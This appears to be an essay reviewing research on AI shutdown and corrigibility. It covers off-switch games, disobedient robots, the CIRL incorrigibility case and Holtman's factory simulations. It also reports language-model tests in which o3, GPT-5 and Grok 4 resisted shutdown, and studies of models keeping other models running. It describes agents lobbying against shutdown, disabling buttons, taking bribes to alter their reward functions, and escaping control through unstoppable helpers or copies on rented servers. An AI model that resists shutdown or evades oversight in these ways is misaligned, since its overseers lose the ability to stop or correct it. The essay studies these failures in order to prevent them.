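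Suppose the human is rational, which here means that she allows the action exactly when U_a is at least 0. The three options then have these expected values:

- Acting at once is worth E[U_a].
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth E[max(U_a, 0)], because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm.

Waiting beats acting at once by P(U_a < 0) · E[−U_a | U_a < 0], the expected harm the human prevents. It beats switching off by P(U_a > 0) · E[U_a | U_a > 0], the expected benefit of good proposals. Neither quantity can be negative. If the robot thinks U_a could be positive or negative, both quantities are positive and waiting is the only optimal choice.

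*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob believes that the booking's value to her is spread evenly between −40 and 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice says yes with probability 0.6, and in those cases the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Asking is worth 8 more because it avoids the bookings that would harm Alice, which have probability 0.4 and an average loss of 20. If Rob instead believes that the value is spread evenly between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so asking is better by only 0.5.

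The argument requires Alice's answer to depend on what the hotel is worth to her. If lightning switched Rob off at random, waiting would be worth only a fraction of the value of booking, so it could never be better than both booking and doing nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this dependence on Alice's valuation distinguishes an off switch from an ordinary breakdown.

The theorem shows only that the robot has a reason to leave the switch working at D1. Once the robot has chosen to wait, the human's decision takes effect automatically, so the shutdown incentive at D2 has to be shown separately. This is easy when the human is rational, because a robot that has just heard "no" knows that U_a is negative and would do better to stop even if it could still go ahead.

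The robot has a reason to stop only when the instruction is evidence about U_a. If the hotel company tests Rob by sending stop messages at random, and Rob can recognise such a message, Rob learns nothing about Alice from it. The booking is still worth 10 on average, so Rob does best to book if it can. Obedience under do(H=0) requires Rob to stop in this test too. Uncertainty about Alice's preferences doesn't give the agent a reason to stop there, but the penalty does, because it applies whatever caused the instruction.

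### When the human makes mistakes

A robot that is certain of U_a waits only if the human is perfectly rational, since it can gain nothing from her answer and any error she made would lower its utility. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

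Between these extremes, the paper models a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. She allows the action with probability π(U_a) = 1/(1 + exp(−U_a/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If the robot's belief about U_a is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U_a)] − |μ| · P(correction),

where π′ is the slope of π, and a correction means that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the human's choice responds strongly to U_a. The second is what the robot would lose if her corrections were random.

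If μ = 1 and σ = 1, acting at once is worth 1. With a perfectly rational human, waiting is worth about 1.08. With β = 0.2, the human wrongly blocks an action worth 1 about 0.7% of the time, and waiting is worth about 1.07. With β = 1, she blocks it 27% of the time and waiting is worth 0.87, so the robot does better to bypass her.

Making the robot less sure of itself would strengthen its reason to wait. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that uncertainty beyond what the evidence supports lowers the value the robot produces, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

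Later work relaxed the assumptions about how people err. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any beliefs and any pattern of irrationality, and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is boundedly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility. Uncertainty is necessary in that result but may not be sufficient.

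How much error makes asking worse than booking without asking depends on the robot's confidence. Neth supposes that Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, whether because Rob mishears her, she is deceiving herself, or she has a strategic reason to mislead. When Rob believes that the hotel's value lies between −10 and 90, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε and booking without asking is worth 40, so asking is the worse choice once ε exceeds about 1.2%. For the less confident Rob, who believes the value lies between −40 and 60, the limit is about 31%.

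The D2 comparison fails at the same point. At ε = 2%, the confident Rob receives a "no" in 11.6% of cases. A few of these are mistaken refusals of a hotel Alice would have liked, where the booking would have been worth 45 to her on average. The rest are correct refusals, where the booking would have been worth only −5 on average. Rob therefore estimates that a booking Alice has just refused is still worth about 2.8, and it would book if it still could. Neth concludes that wanting to learn is different from deferring, because Rob would always accept Alice's answer as free information but might then ignore it.

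Neth accepts that Rob is right to ignore a signal it has good reason to distrust, provided its starting beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to protect people who had specified a robot's objective incorrectly. If that protection depends on the robot's prior beliefs about human preferences, designers have to specify those beliefs correctly instead, which is presumably just as hard. The stakes in the hotel example are also low. Neth borrows another of Russell's examples, in which a confident robot might go ahead without asking with a climate plan that would permanently turn the sky orange.

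This reply seems right about guarantees, but it leaves open how often a carefully built robot would refuse. Neth gives no estimate, arguing only that misleading signals are common enough to take seriously. He also argues that some agents would not value the information. Good's theorem, which underlies the game, shows that free information never lowers expected utility. But it assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may rationally avoid evidence that could mislead it. Exact updating is also computationally intractable, so a realistic agent should allow for the chance that it will update badly.

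Repeated orders create a further difficulty because the robot learns from each one. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers the human's preferences from her orders and acts on its estimate. The paper proves that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. When she isn't, the inferring robot can do better, and all of its advantage comes from the orders it disobeys. In simulations with ten actions and ten features the human might care about, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were in fact optimal. A robot told to shut down after years of service would therefore have little uncertainty left about the human's preferences.

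The robot's model can also rule out shutdown from the start. Milli and colleagues show that such a robot follows an order only if some set of preferences in its model would make that order best. In their example, one action raises two quantities by a unit each, another lowers both by a unit, and a third leaves them unchanged. Whatever weights the human gives the two quantities, either raising or lowering them scores at least as high as leaving them unchanged. If the third action is "shut down", it is never strictly better than both alternatives, however much the robot learns.

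In their experiments with faulty models, a robot whose model lacked features the human cared about obeyed too seldom and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model had unnecessary features obeyed more than it needed to but still did well. They suggest letting the robot obey a first batch of orders, ten in their test, while it checks how often it would have followed a first order if left to decide for itself. If the rate is well below one, its model is probably wrong and it should keep obeying. This method improved the results when features were missing. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders but should err on the side of obedience for now.

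### When the agent knows something the human doesn't

An agent may have reason to override an instruction from even a perfectly rational human, because she may know less than it does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the game to a human and an assistant who each see only part of the situation. In its example, a human wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or version 2.0, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one of the versions, also with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0.

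| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human has to decide without knowing which code it has. Running the code is worth an average of −1 on version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. The average payoff is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code, the average rises to 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal arrangement, so the assistant runs code without asking her half the time even though it shares her goals exactly.

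The example is even more awkward at D2. Suppose the assistant has legacy code, waits, and hears the human refuse. She refuses only on version 1.0, so the assistant can infer from her refusal that the code would work and is worth +3, which makes her instruction to stop evidence for carrying on. This could not happen in the original game, because the human knew everything relevant to the decision.

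In this case, if the assistant could tell the human which code it had, she could make every decision herself and the average payoff would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one party can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. Without communication, the assistant can always defer to the human if its observations add nothing to hers, and never needs to defer if hers add nothing to its own.

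Partial measures are less reliable. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which the assistant defers less when the human is given more information or the assistant is given less. Limited communication can also reduce deference. Measures that add information never lower the payoff, but a designer who wants deference for its own sake cannot count on any of these measures to produce it.

### When the agent is sure of its mistake

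In the examples so far, the robot's set of possible rewards includes the human's true reward. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programming error excludes it. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an AI system tries to maximise a human's reward while learning from her behaviour what that reward is.

Carey's system can choose a risky action or a safe one. The safe action is worth 1 to the human. The risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which, so it is worth either 2 or −50. The programmers get this formula right with probability 0.9. Otherwise they make a sign error, and the system believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

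The faulty system is uncertain about θ, as the theory recommends, and treats the human's orders as evidence about θ. But the risky action looks better to it than the safe one under both values of θ, so no order can change its choice. In the 5% of cases where the formula is wrong and θ = 1, the human loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. She can gain at most 2 in each of the other cases, so the expected value is negative whatever she does.

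Carey then lets the system shut down after it has started the risky action but before the harm occurs. A working system would have a reason to do so if told to. The faulty system compares 0 for shutting down with 2 or 54 for continuing, so it continues. The same 5% of cases still result in a loss of 50, and the expected value is still negative.

The result changes if the system is hard-coded to shut down when the human tells it to. She can then order the safe action first, and order shutdown if the system starts on the risky one anyway. A working system follows the first order and earns 1. A faulty system ignores it, starts on the risky action and then shuts down, earning 0. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

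Carey concludes that a shutdown button should rely on as little as possible. People need it most when their other assurances have failed, so it should work as long as one small module is correct, even if the reward function or the prior is wrong. For the same reason, he doubts the check proposed by Milli and colleagues, since a system that guards against some modelling errors can remain incorrigible with respect to others. The numbers are invented and show only what is possible. Still, a sign error is a modest mistake, and any error that made continuing look better under every hypothesis the system considers would have the same result.

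Hard-coding is thus the most robust of the three methods at D2, provided the system reaches D2 with the rule intact. But the faulty system still rates continuing higher than stopping, so it has a reason to avoid the situations in which the rule applies, as Carey shows in further games. The penalty is nearly as robust when the instruction is clear, because it keeps U_N out of the comparison, but it becomes vulnerable to errors in U_N as doubt about the instruction grows. The third method, uncertainty about the human's utility, depends on the most assumptions.

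### What tests on language models measure

Researchers have tried to observe the D2 choice directly in language models. Nobody wrote an explicit V for these models, so researchers can only record what the models do and infer why.

The largest study that Thorstad reviews is the maths-problem experiment by Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a safety organisation. They counted a model as resisting if it answered further questions after the request that should have shut it down. According to Thorstad, they then progressively strengthened the instruction to comply.

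| Instruction about shutdown | Resistance |
| --- | --- |
| None | 88% to 95% in o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 |
| Comply with shutdown | 0% in GPT-5, 2% in o3, 72% in Grok 4 |
| Comply even if it interferes with the task | 67% in Grok 4 |
| Shutdown takes priority over any other instruction | 2% in Grok 4 |

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, used a similar environment to look for the cause of the resistance. The model had to collect a series of problems and submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a warning that the next request would shut the model down, so complying meant leaving the task unfinished. Any action other than immediately making that request counted as non-compliance, even an attempt to save its work, so failures here are not directly comparable with resistance in the earlier study.

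| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied | o3 and o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% | Not reported |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% | Not reported |
| Told that shutdown takes priority, and how to comply | 100% | No resistance |
| Also told that the model would be wiped and replaced | 100% | No resistance |
| Asked to shut down only after finishing the task | 100% | 100% |

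Each figure for Gemini comes from 1,000 episodes and each figure for the OpenAI models from 500. When Gemini failed to comply after an advance instruction, its written reasoning included statements that it needed to finish the task or at least keep its progress. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that conflicting instructions were a simpler explanation for the behaviour than a drive to survive. In their environment, Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than their own, which they took as further evidence that the models were highly sensitive to wording.

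In the penalty formula, let g be what the model would gain by continuing, and let p now be the probability that the user really wants it to stop. The model stops if k > g(1−p)/p. Moving the shutdown to after the task reduces g to almost zero, and the models comply every time, which counts against any strong preference for staying on regardless of the task. The threat to wipe the model should raise g if the model values its own survival, but compliance stayed at 100%.

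The effect of clarifying the instruction is harder to interpret. A prompt saying that shutdown takes priority makes it more likely that the user wants a stop, which raises p, and tells the model to give that wish more weight, which raises k. Either change would increase compliance. The ambiguity explanation focuses on p, but a reader who commented on the Google DeepMind post focused on k, arguing that the model does work out that staying on would serve its goal but currently gives explicit instructions more weight. The reader added that patching each such case with a prompt would not work for long, because longer training on extended tasks would strengthen that reasoning. A co-author replied that a model protecting its current task is enough to explain the data, without a general tendency towards self-preservation.

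This disagreement is narrower than it looks. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food*, Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, also attributes the behaviour to a strong drive to complete tasks, not to a survival drive. Palisade Research blames training methods that produce models which "go hard" at tasks and are harder to interrupt as a result. But a drive to complete the task is enough to create the shutdown problem. The delivery robot barricaded the control room so that it could deliver its parcels. A model that ranks finishing its maths above a stop instruction it has clearly understood lacks the shutdown incentive, whether or not it values its own survival. The uncertainty is over whether the models clearly understood the instruction.

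For most models the evidence favours misunderstanding, since a plain statement of priority was enough to stop the resistance. Misunderstanding explains Grok 4's behaviour less well, because it still resisted in 67% of runs after the prompt said to allow shutdown even at the expense of the task. Zero failures in 1,000 episodes is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and the result applies to only one environment and one wording. Rajamanoharan and Nanda do not claim that their instructions would work elsewhere.

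The models may not have believed the situation was real either. In a third of the episodes where Gemini had no advance instruction and failed to comply, it considered in its reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. It did so in 89% of the failures that followed an advance instruction, though there were fewer of these. Both the failures and the successes might look different in a setting the model believed was real.

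Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations and that some future ones probably will too. He objects to inferring from these results that future systems will resist when their actions would cause an existential catastrophe. The results from Schlatter and colleagues come from one task in one study, and the task involved no significant harm. Most of the resistance after explicit instructions came from one of the thirteen models, and the DeepMind results suggest that clearer requests would remove much of the rest.

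These points are persuasive against the catastrophic conclusion, but his third needs a qualification. Grok 4 stands out only when the prompt mentions compliance. When it doesn't, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4, and real users will not always remember to say that shutdown comes first. Rajamanoharan and Nanda similarly concede that the results are evidence of accident risk, in which an unclear instruction leads to harm that neither the user nor the model intended.

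Fortune (2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing once the prompts no longer stressed the importance of the goal. The researchers added that businesses almost never use such language in their prompts. The same article covers experiments at Berkeley and Santa Cruz that also left out this language, but still found models acting to keep other models running, especially ones they had worked well with. The seven models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, are no longer at the frontier. In a second Fortune article (2026), the researchers suggest explanations including imitation of human loyalty in the training data and a general aversion to harming other agents.

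Protecting another model differs from refusing to stop oneself, but the two overlap under the definition of S, which requires that everything the agent has set running also stops. A model might close its own process on request but still prefer to keep its helpers running. It would then fail the shutdown incentive criterion for a reason unrelated to finishing a task, so clearer task instructions would not help.

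A more informative test would keep the instruction equally clear and vary only the value of the task the model would have to abandon. An agent whose objective drops U_N when it is told to stop would comply equally often whether the task was trivial or important. If compliance fell as the task became more valuable, the model would either have some doubt about the instruction or be weighing it against the task. Repeating the test with several independent confirmations of the instruction would help distinguish these explanations, since confirmation should remove the doubt without changing how the model weighs the instruction against the task.

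## Shutdown ability: whether the agent can still be stopped

A model that complied every time in such a test might still have left a process running from an hour earlier that no command can stop. Whether full shutdown is possible depends on what the agent did before the instruction, so shutdown ability is a condition on D1. For each first action a1, let

A(a1) = max over a2 of P(S=0 ; a1, do(H=0), a2).

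A(a1) is the highest probability of full shutdown that any second action can still achieve after the first action, a1. a1 preserves shutdown ability if A(a1) is 1, or if A(a1) meets a lower threshold that the designer accepts.

As with obedience, do(H=0) makes the condition cover instructions that come at unusual times. The probability averages over whatever the agent doesn't know. For example, a helper might stop only when given a password that the agent has lost. If the agent gets one guess among ten equally likely passwords, A(a1) is 0.1, even though one of the ten would work.

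Delegation can gradually reduce shutdown ability without any single bad decision. If each helper obeys a stop signal with probability 0.99, independently of the others, an agent with one helper has A = 0.99, but an agent with a hundred has A = 0.99^100, or about 0.37. For A to be 0.99 with a hundred helpers, each could fail to obey only about one stop signal in 10,000.

The delivery robot satisfies the formula even after cutting the wire from its switch, because it could still halt its own motors, so some second action gives S=0. But it would never learn that anybody had flipped the switch, so it could guarantee shutdown only by stopping whether or not anyone asked. A stricter version therefore requires a rule that uses only what the agent observes at D2. The rule must stop the agent under do(H=0) but let it continue under do(H=1), which is impossible once the wire is cut.

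Carey and Everitt assume shutdown ability in their proofs about two earlier designs, utility indifference and causal indifference. For utility indifference, they assume that the agent can still obey after any first action it might favour. This assumption fails if the agent has an option like the unstoppable helper. For causal indifference, they assume only that at least one obedient policy exists.

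### The human's own power to stop the agent

In Carey and Everitt's model, the instruction can also shut the agent down directly, as when somebody pulls the plug on a robot, whatever the robot chose at D2. To measure this power, take the lowest probability of shutdown over the agent's second actions instead of the highest:

F(a1) = min over a2 of P(S=0 ; a1, do(H=0), a2).

A robot with its plug within easy reach has F = A = 1. An agent that has copied itself to a thousand rented servers and still controls them all has A = 1, but F = 0 if nobody else knows where the servers are. Only the agent can then stop itself, so whether it shuts down depends on its shutdown incentive. Once it has launched a helper that obeys no one, F and A are both 0. The probability that an instruction leads to shutdown lies between F and A, depending on what the agent chooses at D2.

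In *The Off-Switch Game*, the human can press the off switch, but the robot can disable it first. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses the term "switch-access preservation" for the agent's part in keeping such a switch usable. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, points out that keeping a switch usable is often easy for a limited system such as a self-driving car. Designers build in an emergency switch and make sure that nothing the car controls can damage it or keep people away from it. This becomes hard when an agent can build or take over new equipment without limit, which Holtman thinks any sufficiently advanced agent with an internet connection can do.

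People may struggle to stop such an agent even if it does nothing to resist. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examined cutting the electricity as a last resort and concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do it both quickly and lawfully. They considered the case in which a power cut would be most useful, a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Officials might also struggle to locate the agent, and on-site backup power might keep it running, as it did for data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events. Colgan and colleagues add that current policy proposals deal with who should decide to stop a system (who sets H in the timeline) but neglect how anyone would carry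 out the decision (the link from H to S).

### A factory that neglects its off switch

Holtman simulated an agent that loses shutdown ability through neglect. It runs a car factory for 25 time steps, and in each step it can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. An electric car is always worth 1 to the agent. A petrol car is worth 2 until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 afterwards. Stopping petrol production counts as shutdown here, although the factory may go on making electric cars. If the agent doesn't interfere, people press the button at the end of step 6. The agent can also build just nine petrol cars in a step and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. It predicts the consequences of its actions perfectly because it can run a copy of the simulator.

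Without any safety measure, the agent responds correctly to the button but lobbies to delay it. If its lobbying is effective enough, nobody presses the button before the factory closes. The first part of Holtman's safety layer, a form of utility indifference, is a one-off payment at the moment of the press:

payment = V_N − V_S.

V_N is the reward the agent would get from then on if nobody had pressed the button, and V_S is the reward it can get under the shutdown utility. In the factory, petrol cars would have given a reward of 20 per step and electric cars give 10, so the compensating reward makes up the missing 10 for every remaining step, with later steps discounted. The agent then neither gains nor loses reward from the button press, and in the simulations it stopped lobbying at every level of lobbying power tested.

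The compensating reward has a side effect: it removes the agent's reason to protect the electric line, which the agent doesn't use until somebody presses the button. If something is going to wreck the line, V_S falls from 10 a step to 0, but the compensating reward rises from 10 a step to 20, so the agent's total stays the same. Holtman tested this with a process that would disable the line at step 10 unless the agent intervened at step 3, which meant giving up one car. The agent with no safety layer intervened. The agent with the compensating reward didn't, and after the press it built electric cars for three steps and then stood idle.

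The same thing happens with subagents. Holtman let the agent build a second petrol line, run by a subagent that either obeys a stop signal or can't process one. Both versions cost the same. The agent with no safety layer foresaw that the button would be pressed and that petrol cars would then bring losses, so it built the stoppable line. With the payment in place, the agent was indifferent between the two. It had a reason to keep subagents stoppable because it anticipated the press, and the payment that stopped the lobbying also removed that reason.

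The second part of the layer is a penalty of 10,000 for every step in which V_S is below a threshold, which Holtman set at 5. It applies both before people press the button and in the imagined future that determines V_N. The penalty therefore doesn't depend on when they press it, and gives the agent no reason to lobby.

| Agent | Lobbies about the press | Pays to protect the electric line | Second petrol line |
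| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No safety layer | Yes | Yes | Stoppable |
| Payment only | No | No | Either |
| Payment and penalty | No | Yes | Stoppable |
| 90% of the payment, no penalty | Slightly | Not tested | Stoppable |

Cutting the compensation to 90% makes the agent take some account of the button press again when it plans. That is enough to keep the subagent stoppable, but it also restores a weak incentive to lobby.

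Holtman added a sixth desideratum to the five from Soares and colleagues. It requires the objective to give the agent an incentive to maintain the sensors and actuators it needs for minimally successful shutdown. The penalty resembles the threshold Aslund and Carey proposed, but it protects less because it is finite, so a large enough error in U_N can outweigh it.

Even with both parts in place, the agent sent the stop signal to its second line only after the button press. The signal takes a step to arrive, so the line built another ten petrol cars, which lowered the shutdown utility by 20. The agent with no safety layer had sent the signal a step early. The penalty does not apply to such delays as long as V_S stays above the threshold. These delays are tolerable in a car factory but might not be in a chemical plant.

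### Subagents and successors

The penalty covers only what the shutdown utility counts. Holtman gives the example of a subagent that builds petrol engines. The shutdown utility counts finished petrol cars, so making engines forever would not lower it, and none of the simulated agents would have a reason to give that subagent a stop function.

Holtman splits the desideratum on subagents and successors into two parts. The first is that the agent must not build subagents that nobody can shut down. For subagents working on sub-goals, such as the engine builder, Holtman relies on an incentive that capable agents would probably have anyway. An agent that can't predict which sub-goals it will pursue later does better with subagents it can stop and reassign. Society could reinforce this incentive by keeping components with built-in stop functions the cheapest to build with. Designers could also penalise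 unstoppable subagents, but they would have to define "subagent" and "stopped" with as few loopholes as possible.

This seems to me the weakest step in the construction. The agent with the safety layer invests as though nobody will press the button. In one simulation, it spent step 6 expanding its petrol-car line, and the button was pressed before it had used the expansion. An agent that plans to make petrol cars indefinitely can be fairly sure it will always need engines, so it has little reason to spend extra resources on an engine builder it can reassign. Even if it can stop the engine builder, the shutdown utility gives it no reason to do so after the button is pressed.

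The second part is that any successor must keep the shutdown behaviour. An agent that rewrites itself at D1 leaves the choice at D2 to a different agent. If the rewrite removes the shutdown utility, the agent that would have chosen to stop no longer exists. This can happen even if the agent doesn't aim to resist shutdown. For example, an agent tidying its own code might delete a shutdown routine simply because the routine had never run.

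Soares and colleagues found that an agent with their indifference objective has no incentive to preserve its shutdown behaviour. Holtman attributes this partly to their model, in which the objective sits outside the world and nothing can alter it, so the agent gains nothing by protecting it. He puts the reward function inside the simulated world, where the agent or anything else can change it. He proves that the agent then has an incentive to protect even the part of the function that governs shutdown, as long as there is some chance that the shutdown button will be pressed.

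The compensating term explains why the agent protects its shutdown utility but not its electric line. Wrecking the line lowers V_S, and the term rises to match. Rewriting the shutdown utility changes neither V_S nor the term, because V_S measures the utility that an agent with the original shutdown utility could get in the same factory. The rewritten agent gets less utility by the original standard, so the rewrite is a loss. In the simulations the agent avoided only rewrites that would affect its behaviour. It was indifferent to a rewrite that raised the value of a petrol car after the press from −2 to 0.5, since it would still have built electric cars at 1 each. It avoided rewrites that raised the value to 1 or more.

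An outsider can bribe the agent to remove this protection. In another simulation, a visitor offered the agent petrol cars if it deleted the compensation term from its reward function. The agent turned down four cars but accepted six, and its successor went back to lobbying. When Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the agent held out for 5,006 cars. If the penalty is too high, however, the agent would divert a lot of resources to guarding its reward function against giant meteorites. An attacker could also extort two cars from it with a barely credible threat to change the function.

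### What Holtman's proof covers

Holtman proves that, under three conditions, the agent acts exactly as a U_S maximiser would once people have pressed the button, and exactly as a maximiser of U_N minus the penalty would before then. First, the agent's best action must never lead to a change in its reward function, no matter who or what would cause the change. Second, the rewards must not depend on which reward function the agent has installed. Third, nothing in the physical world may react to which one it has installed.

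Holtman discovered the problem that the third condition prevents while trying to do without that condition. If the world can react to the installed reward function, the agent gains by building a device that sabotages electric production when it detects a pure shutdown utility. The device never activates, because the real agent runs the combined objective, but it lowers the calculated V_S and so raises the balancing term. In the simulation, the agent built the device and then lobbied for the shutdown button to be pressed early. A more complex version of the balancing term removes this incentive, and the proof for that version doesn't need the third condition.

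The proof therefore covers only what the agent chooses given the state of the button, which leaves out most of shutdown ability. The penalty keeps shutdown equipment working only if the surroundings aren't actively hostile. The argument about subagents with sub-goals is informal. The button is safe only if tampering with it has a downside for the agent. In the simulations, the agent left the button alone when disabling it would reduce that step's output by 1%, and was indifferent when disabling it made no difference to output. When either pressing or disabling the button raised output by 1%, the agent did one or the other, with no preference between them. A gain of a tenth of a petrol car would thus be enough for the agent to disable its own shutdown button, even though it has no incentive to avoid shutdown as such.

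Holtman suggests making the shutdown button harder to tamper with by having a remote centre regularly send the agent a signed permission to continue. The agent treats a missing message as a button press. To disable the button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key from the centre.

An agent that meets all six desiderata can still influence whether or when the button is pressed. Holtman mentions a case, described in a later paper, in which such an agent still does some "lobbying for other reasons". The desiderata remove incentives that come from the button, but an agent can affect the button while pursuing something else. For example, a factory agent might campaign against a steel tariff because cheap steel raises its output. The campaign could take up legislators' time and delay their decision on petrol cars.

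### What counts as shutdown

All of this assumes that someone has defined S=0. Carey and Everitt observe that directly switching off an advanced system may be dangerous, for example if it runs an electricity network, or ineffective if it has already handed its work to other agents. Ideally, they write, the agent would stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user.

For the electricity network, these two aims conflict. If S=0 means every process has halted, the agent can always achieve it, but a city may lose power. If S=0 means human operators have safely taken over, the agent has to keep running the network for perhaps an hour after the instruction, and an observer may struggle to tell an orderly handover from stalling. A deadline would limit the stalling, but the designer would have to choose it before knowing what the agent will control.

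When an agent has handed work on to others, it is unclear how far its responsibility extends. Holtman imagines that the factory agent has started and subsidised a hobby club, whose members enjoy building petrol engines for the agent's cars. Once the stop button is pressed, the agent would probably end the subsidy, but it is much less clear that it should disband the club or stop the members from starting another with their own money. Read literally, "everything it has set running" would include the club. Holtman suggests drawing the boundary with something like property rights. "Stop" could then mean minimising basic physical quantities, such as motion and some kinds of energy conversion, in the parts of the world that the agent owns. This correctly excludes the club, but an agent could evade the requirement by giving its helpers away before the instruction came.

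Shutdown also need not be permanent. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) argues that even if US law recognised future AI systems as persons with a right to continued existence, it would still allow a mandatory off-switch in almost every scenario that matters for safety, provided the switch suspends the system and stores its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its current state. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. Apart from the legal argument, a reversible shutdown reduces the harm of a false alarm, which helps an agent that is unsure whether it was told to shut down. But a stored system can run again, so the definition of S=0 has to cover the means of restarting it, including any timer the agent has set to restart itself.

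Holtman concludes that designers may not need to define a safe full shutdown in advance. They could write a shutdown utility that makes the agent quickly accept authorised updates to U_N. If a helper turned out to be harmful, an update could refer to it directly and list the steps for ending its work safely. Writing the update might be difficult, but it should be easier than foreseeing every case before the agent starts. With this approach, what the agent has to preserve at D1 changes to the ability to receive an update and carry it out. The approach also gives up an advantage Aslund and Carey saw in shutdown, that preparing for it takes only limited effort.

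### When it is unclear whether to stop

An agent may also have to choose between stopping and staying reachable when nobody is there to instruct it. In *Should Corrigibility Edge Cases Provoke Shutdown?*, Harms (2026) considers a corrigible agent that watches its principal, the person whose instructions it follows, die. Harms used to think that the agent should quickly try to leave a note, finish any order it was carrying out and shut down, unless the principal had appointed a successor. He thought it should do the same if the principal went missing for a long time without explanation.

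Harms now thinks it is more corrigible for the agent to become passive. It would stop all external action, much as if it had shut down, but would stay aware of the world and able to think. His intuition is that the agent may be mistaken, and a mistake is easier to correct if the agent can still listen. He reports a debate with someone who holds roughly his old position. They discussed an agent that believes, when first turned on, that its designers did not fully specify some important part of corrigibility. Harms regards the two situations as analogous because in both the agent has no clear way to proceed.

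I think the analogy hides a difference between passivity and shutdown. A passive agent can still receive instructions, but it has not shut down (S is still 1). Passivity is a good alternative to shutdown if the agent is wrong about a fact. For example, if it wrongly believes its principal is dead, the principal can correct it and the agent can resume work. Passivity is a worse alternative if the agent misunderstands corrigibility, because that misunderstanding also affects what it counts as passive and whose instructions it accepts. Shutting down also loses less than the intuition suggests if somebody else can find the note and restart the agent from a stored state. And for a system that runs an electricity network, passivity is no safer than shutdown, since the power fails either way.

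## Optimisation incentive: whether the agent otherwise pursues its objective

A passive agent can meet the first two criteria, as the quitter in the helper example showed, but people build agents to do work. The third criterion therefore sets a standard for what the agent does when H=1. Soares and colleagues wanted the agent to maximise U_N, whereas Thornley requires only that it "otherwise pursue goals competently". This leaves open how much less the agent may achieve because it stays stoppable and still count as competent.

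### Three ways to write the criterion

The most direct formula selects the policy with the highest E[U_N | H=1], the average ordinary utility in the cases where somebody tells the agent to carry on. A second formula uses an intervention instead, E[U_N | do(H=1)], which is the average if the agent were always told to carry on. A third maximises one of these averages, but only over policies that stop on instruction and keep shutdown possible.

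Suppose that in the morning the delivery robot can load an open trailer, load a closed van, or launch a fleet of drones that nobody can recall. At noon its operators read the weather forecast and tell it to stop if a storm is coming, which happens one day in five. The robot can't influence the forecast or the instruction.

| First action | Parcels on a calm day | Parcels if it works through a storm | Average given H=1 | Average under do(H=1) | Can still be stopped |
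| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open trailer | 120 | 0 | 120 | 96 | Yes |
| Closed van | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| Drones | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 | No |

The first formula selects the trailer, and the second selects the drones. The third rules out the drones. It then selects the trailer with the average given H=1, or the van with the average under do(H=1).

The first two formulas disagree even though the robot has no influence over the instruction, because storms affect both the instruction and the deliveries. In this example, the first formula is better for choosing between the two stoppable options. If the operators never miss a storm, and days when the robot stops count as zero, the trailer averages 96 parcels a day and the van 80. The van's average matches the trailer's only if the operators miss four storms in five. Under the second formula, the robot prepares for storms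 in which nobody would ask it to work. When it hears "carry on" at noon, it also fails to treat the instruction as evidence that the afternoon will be calm.

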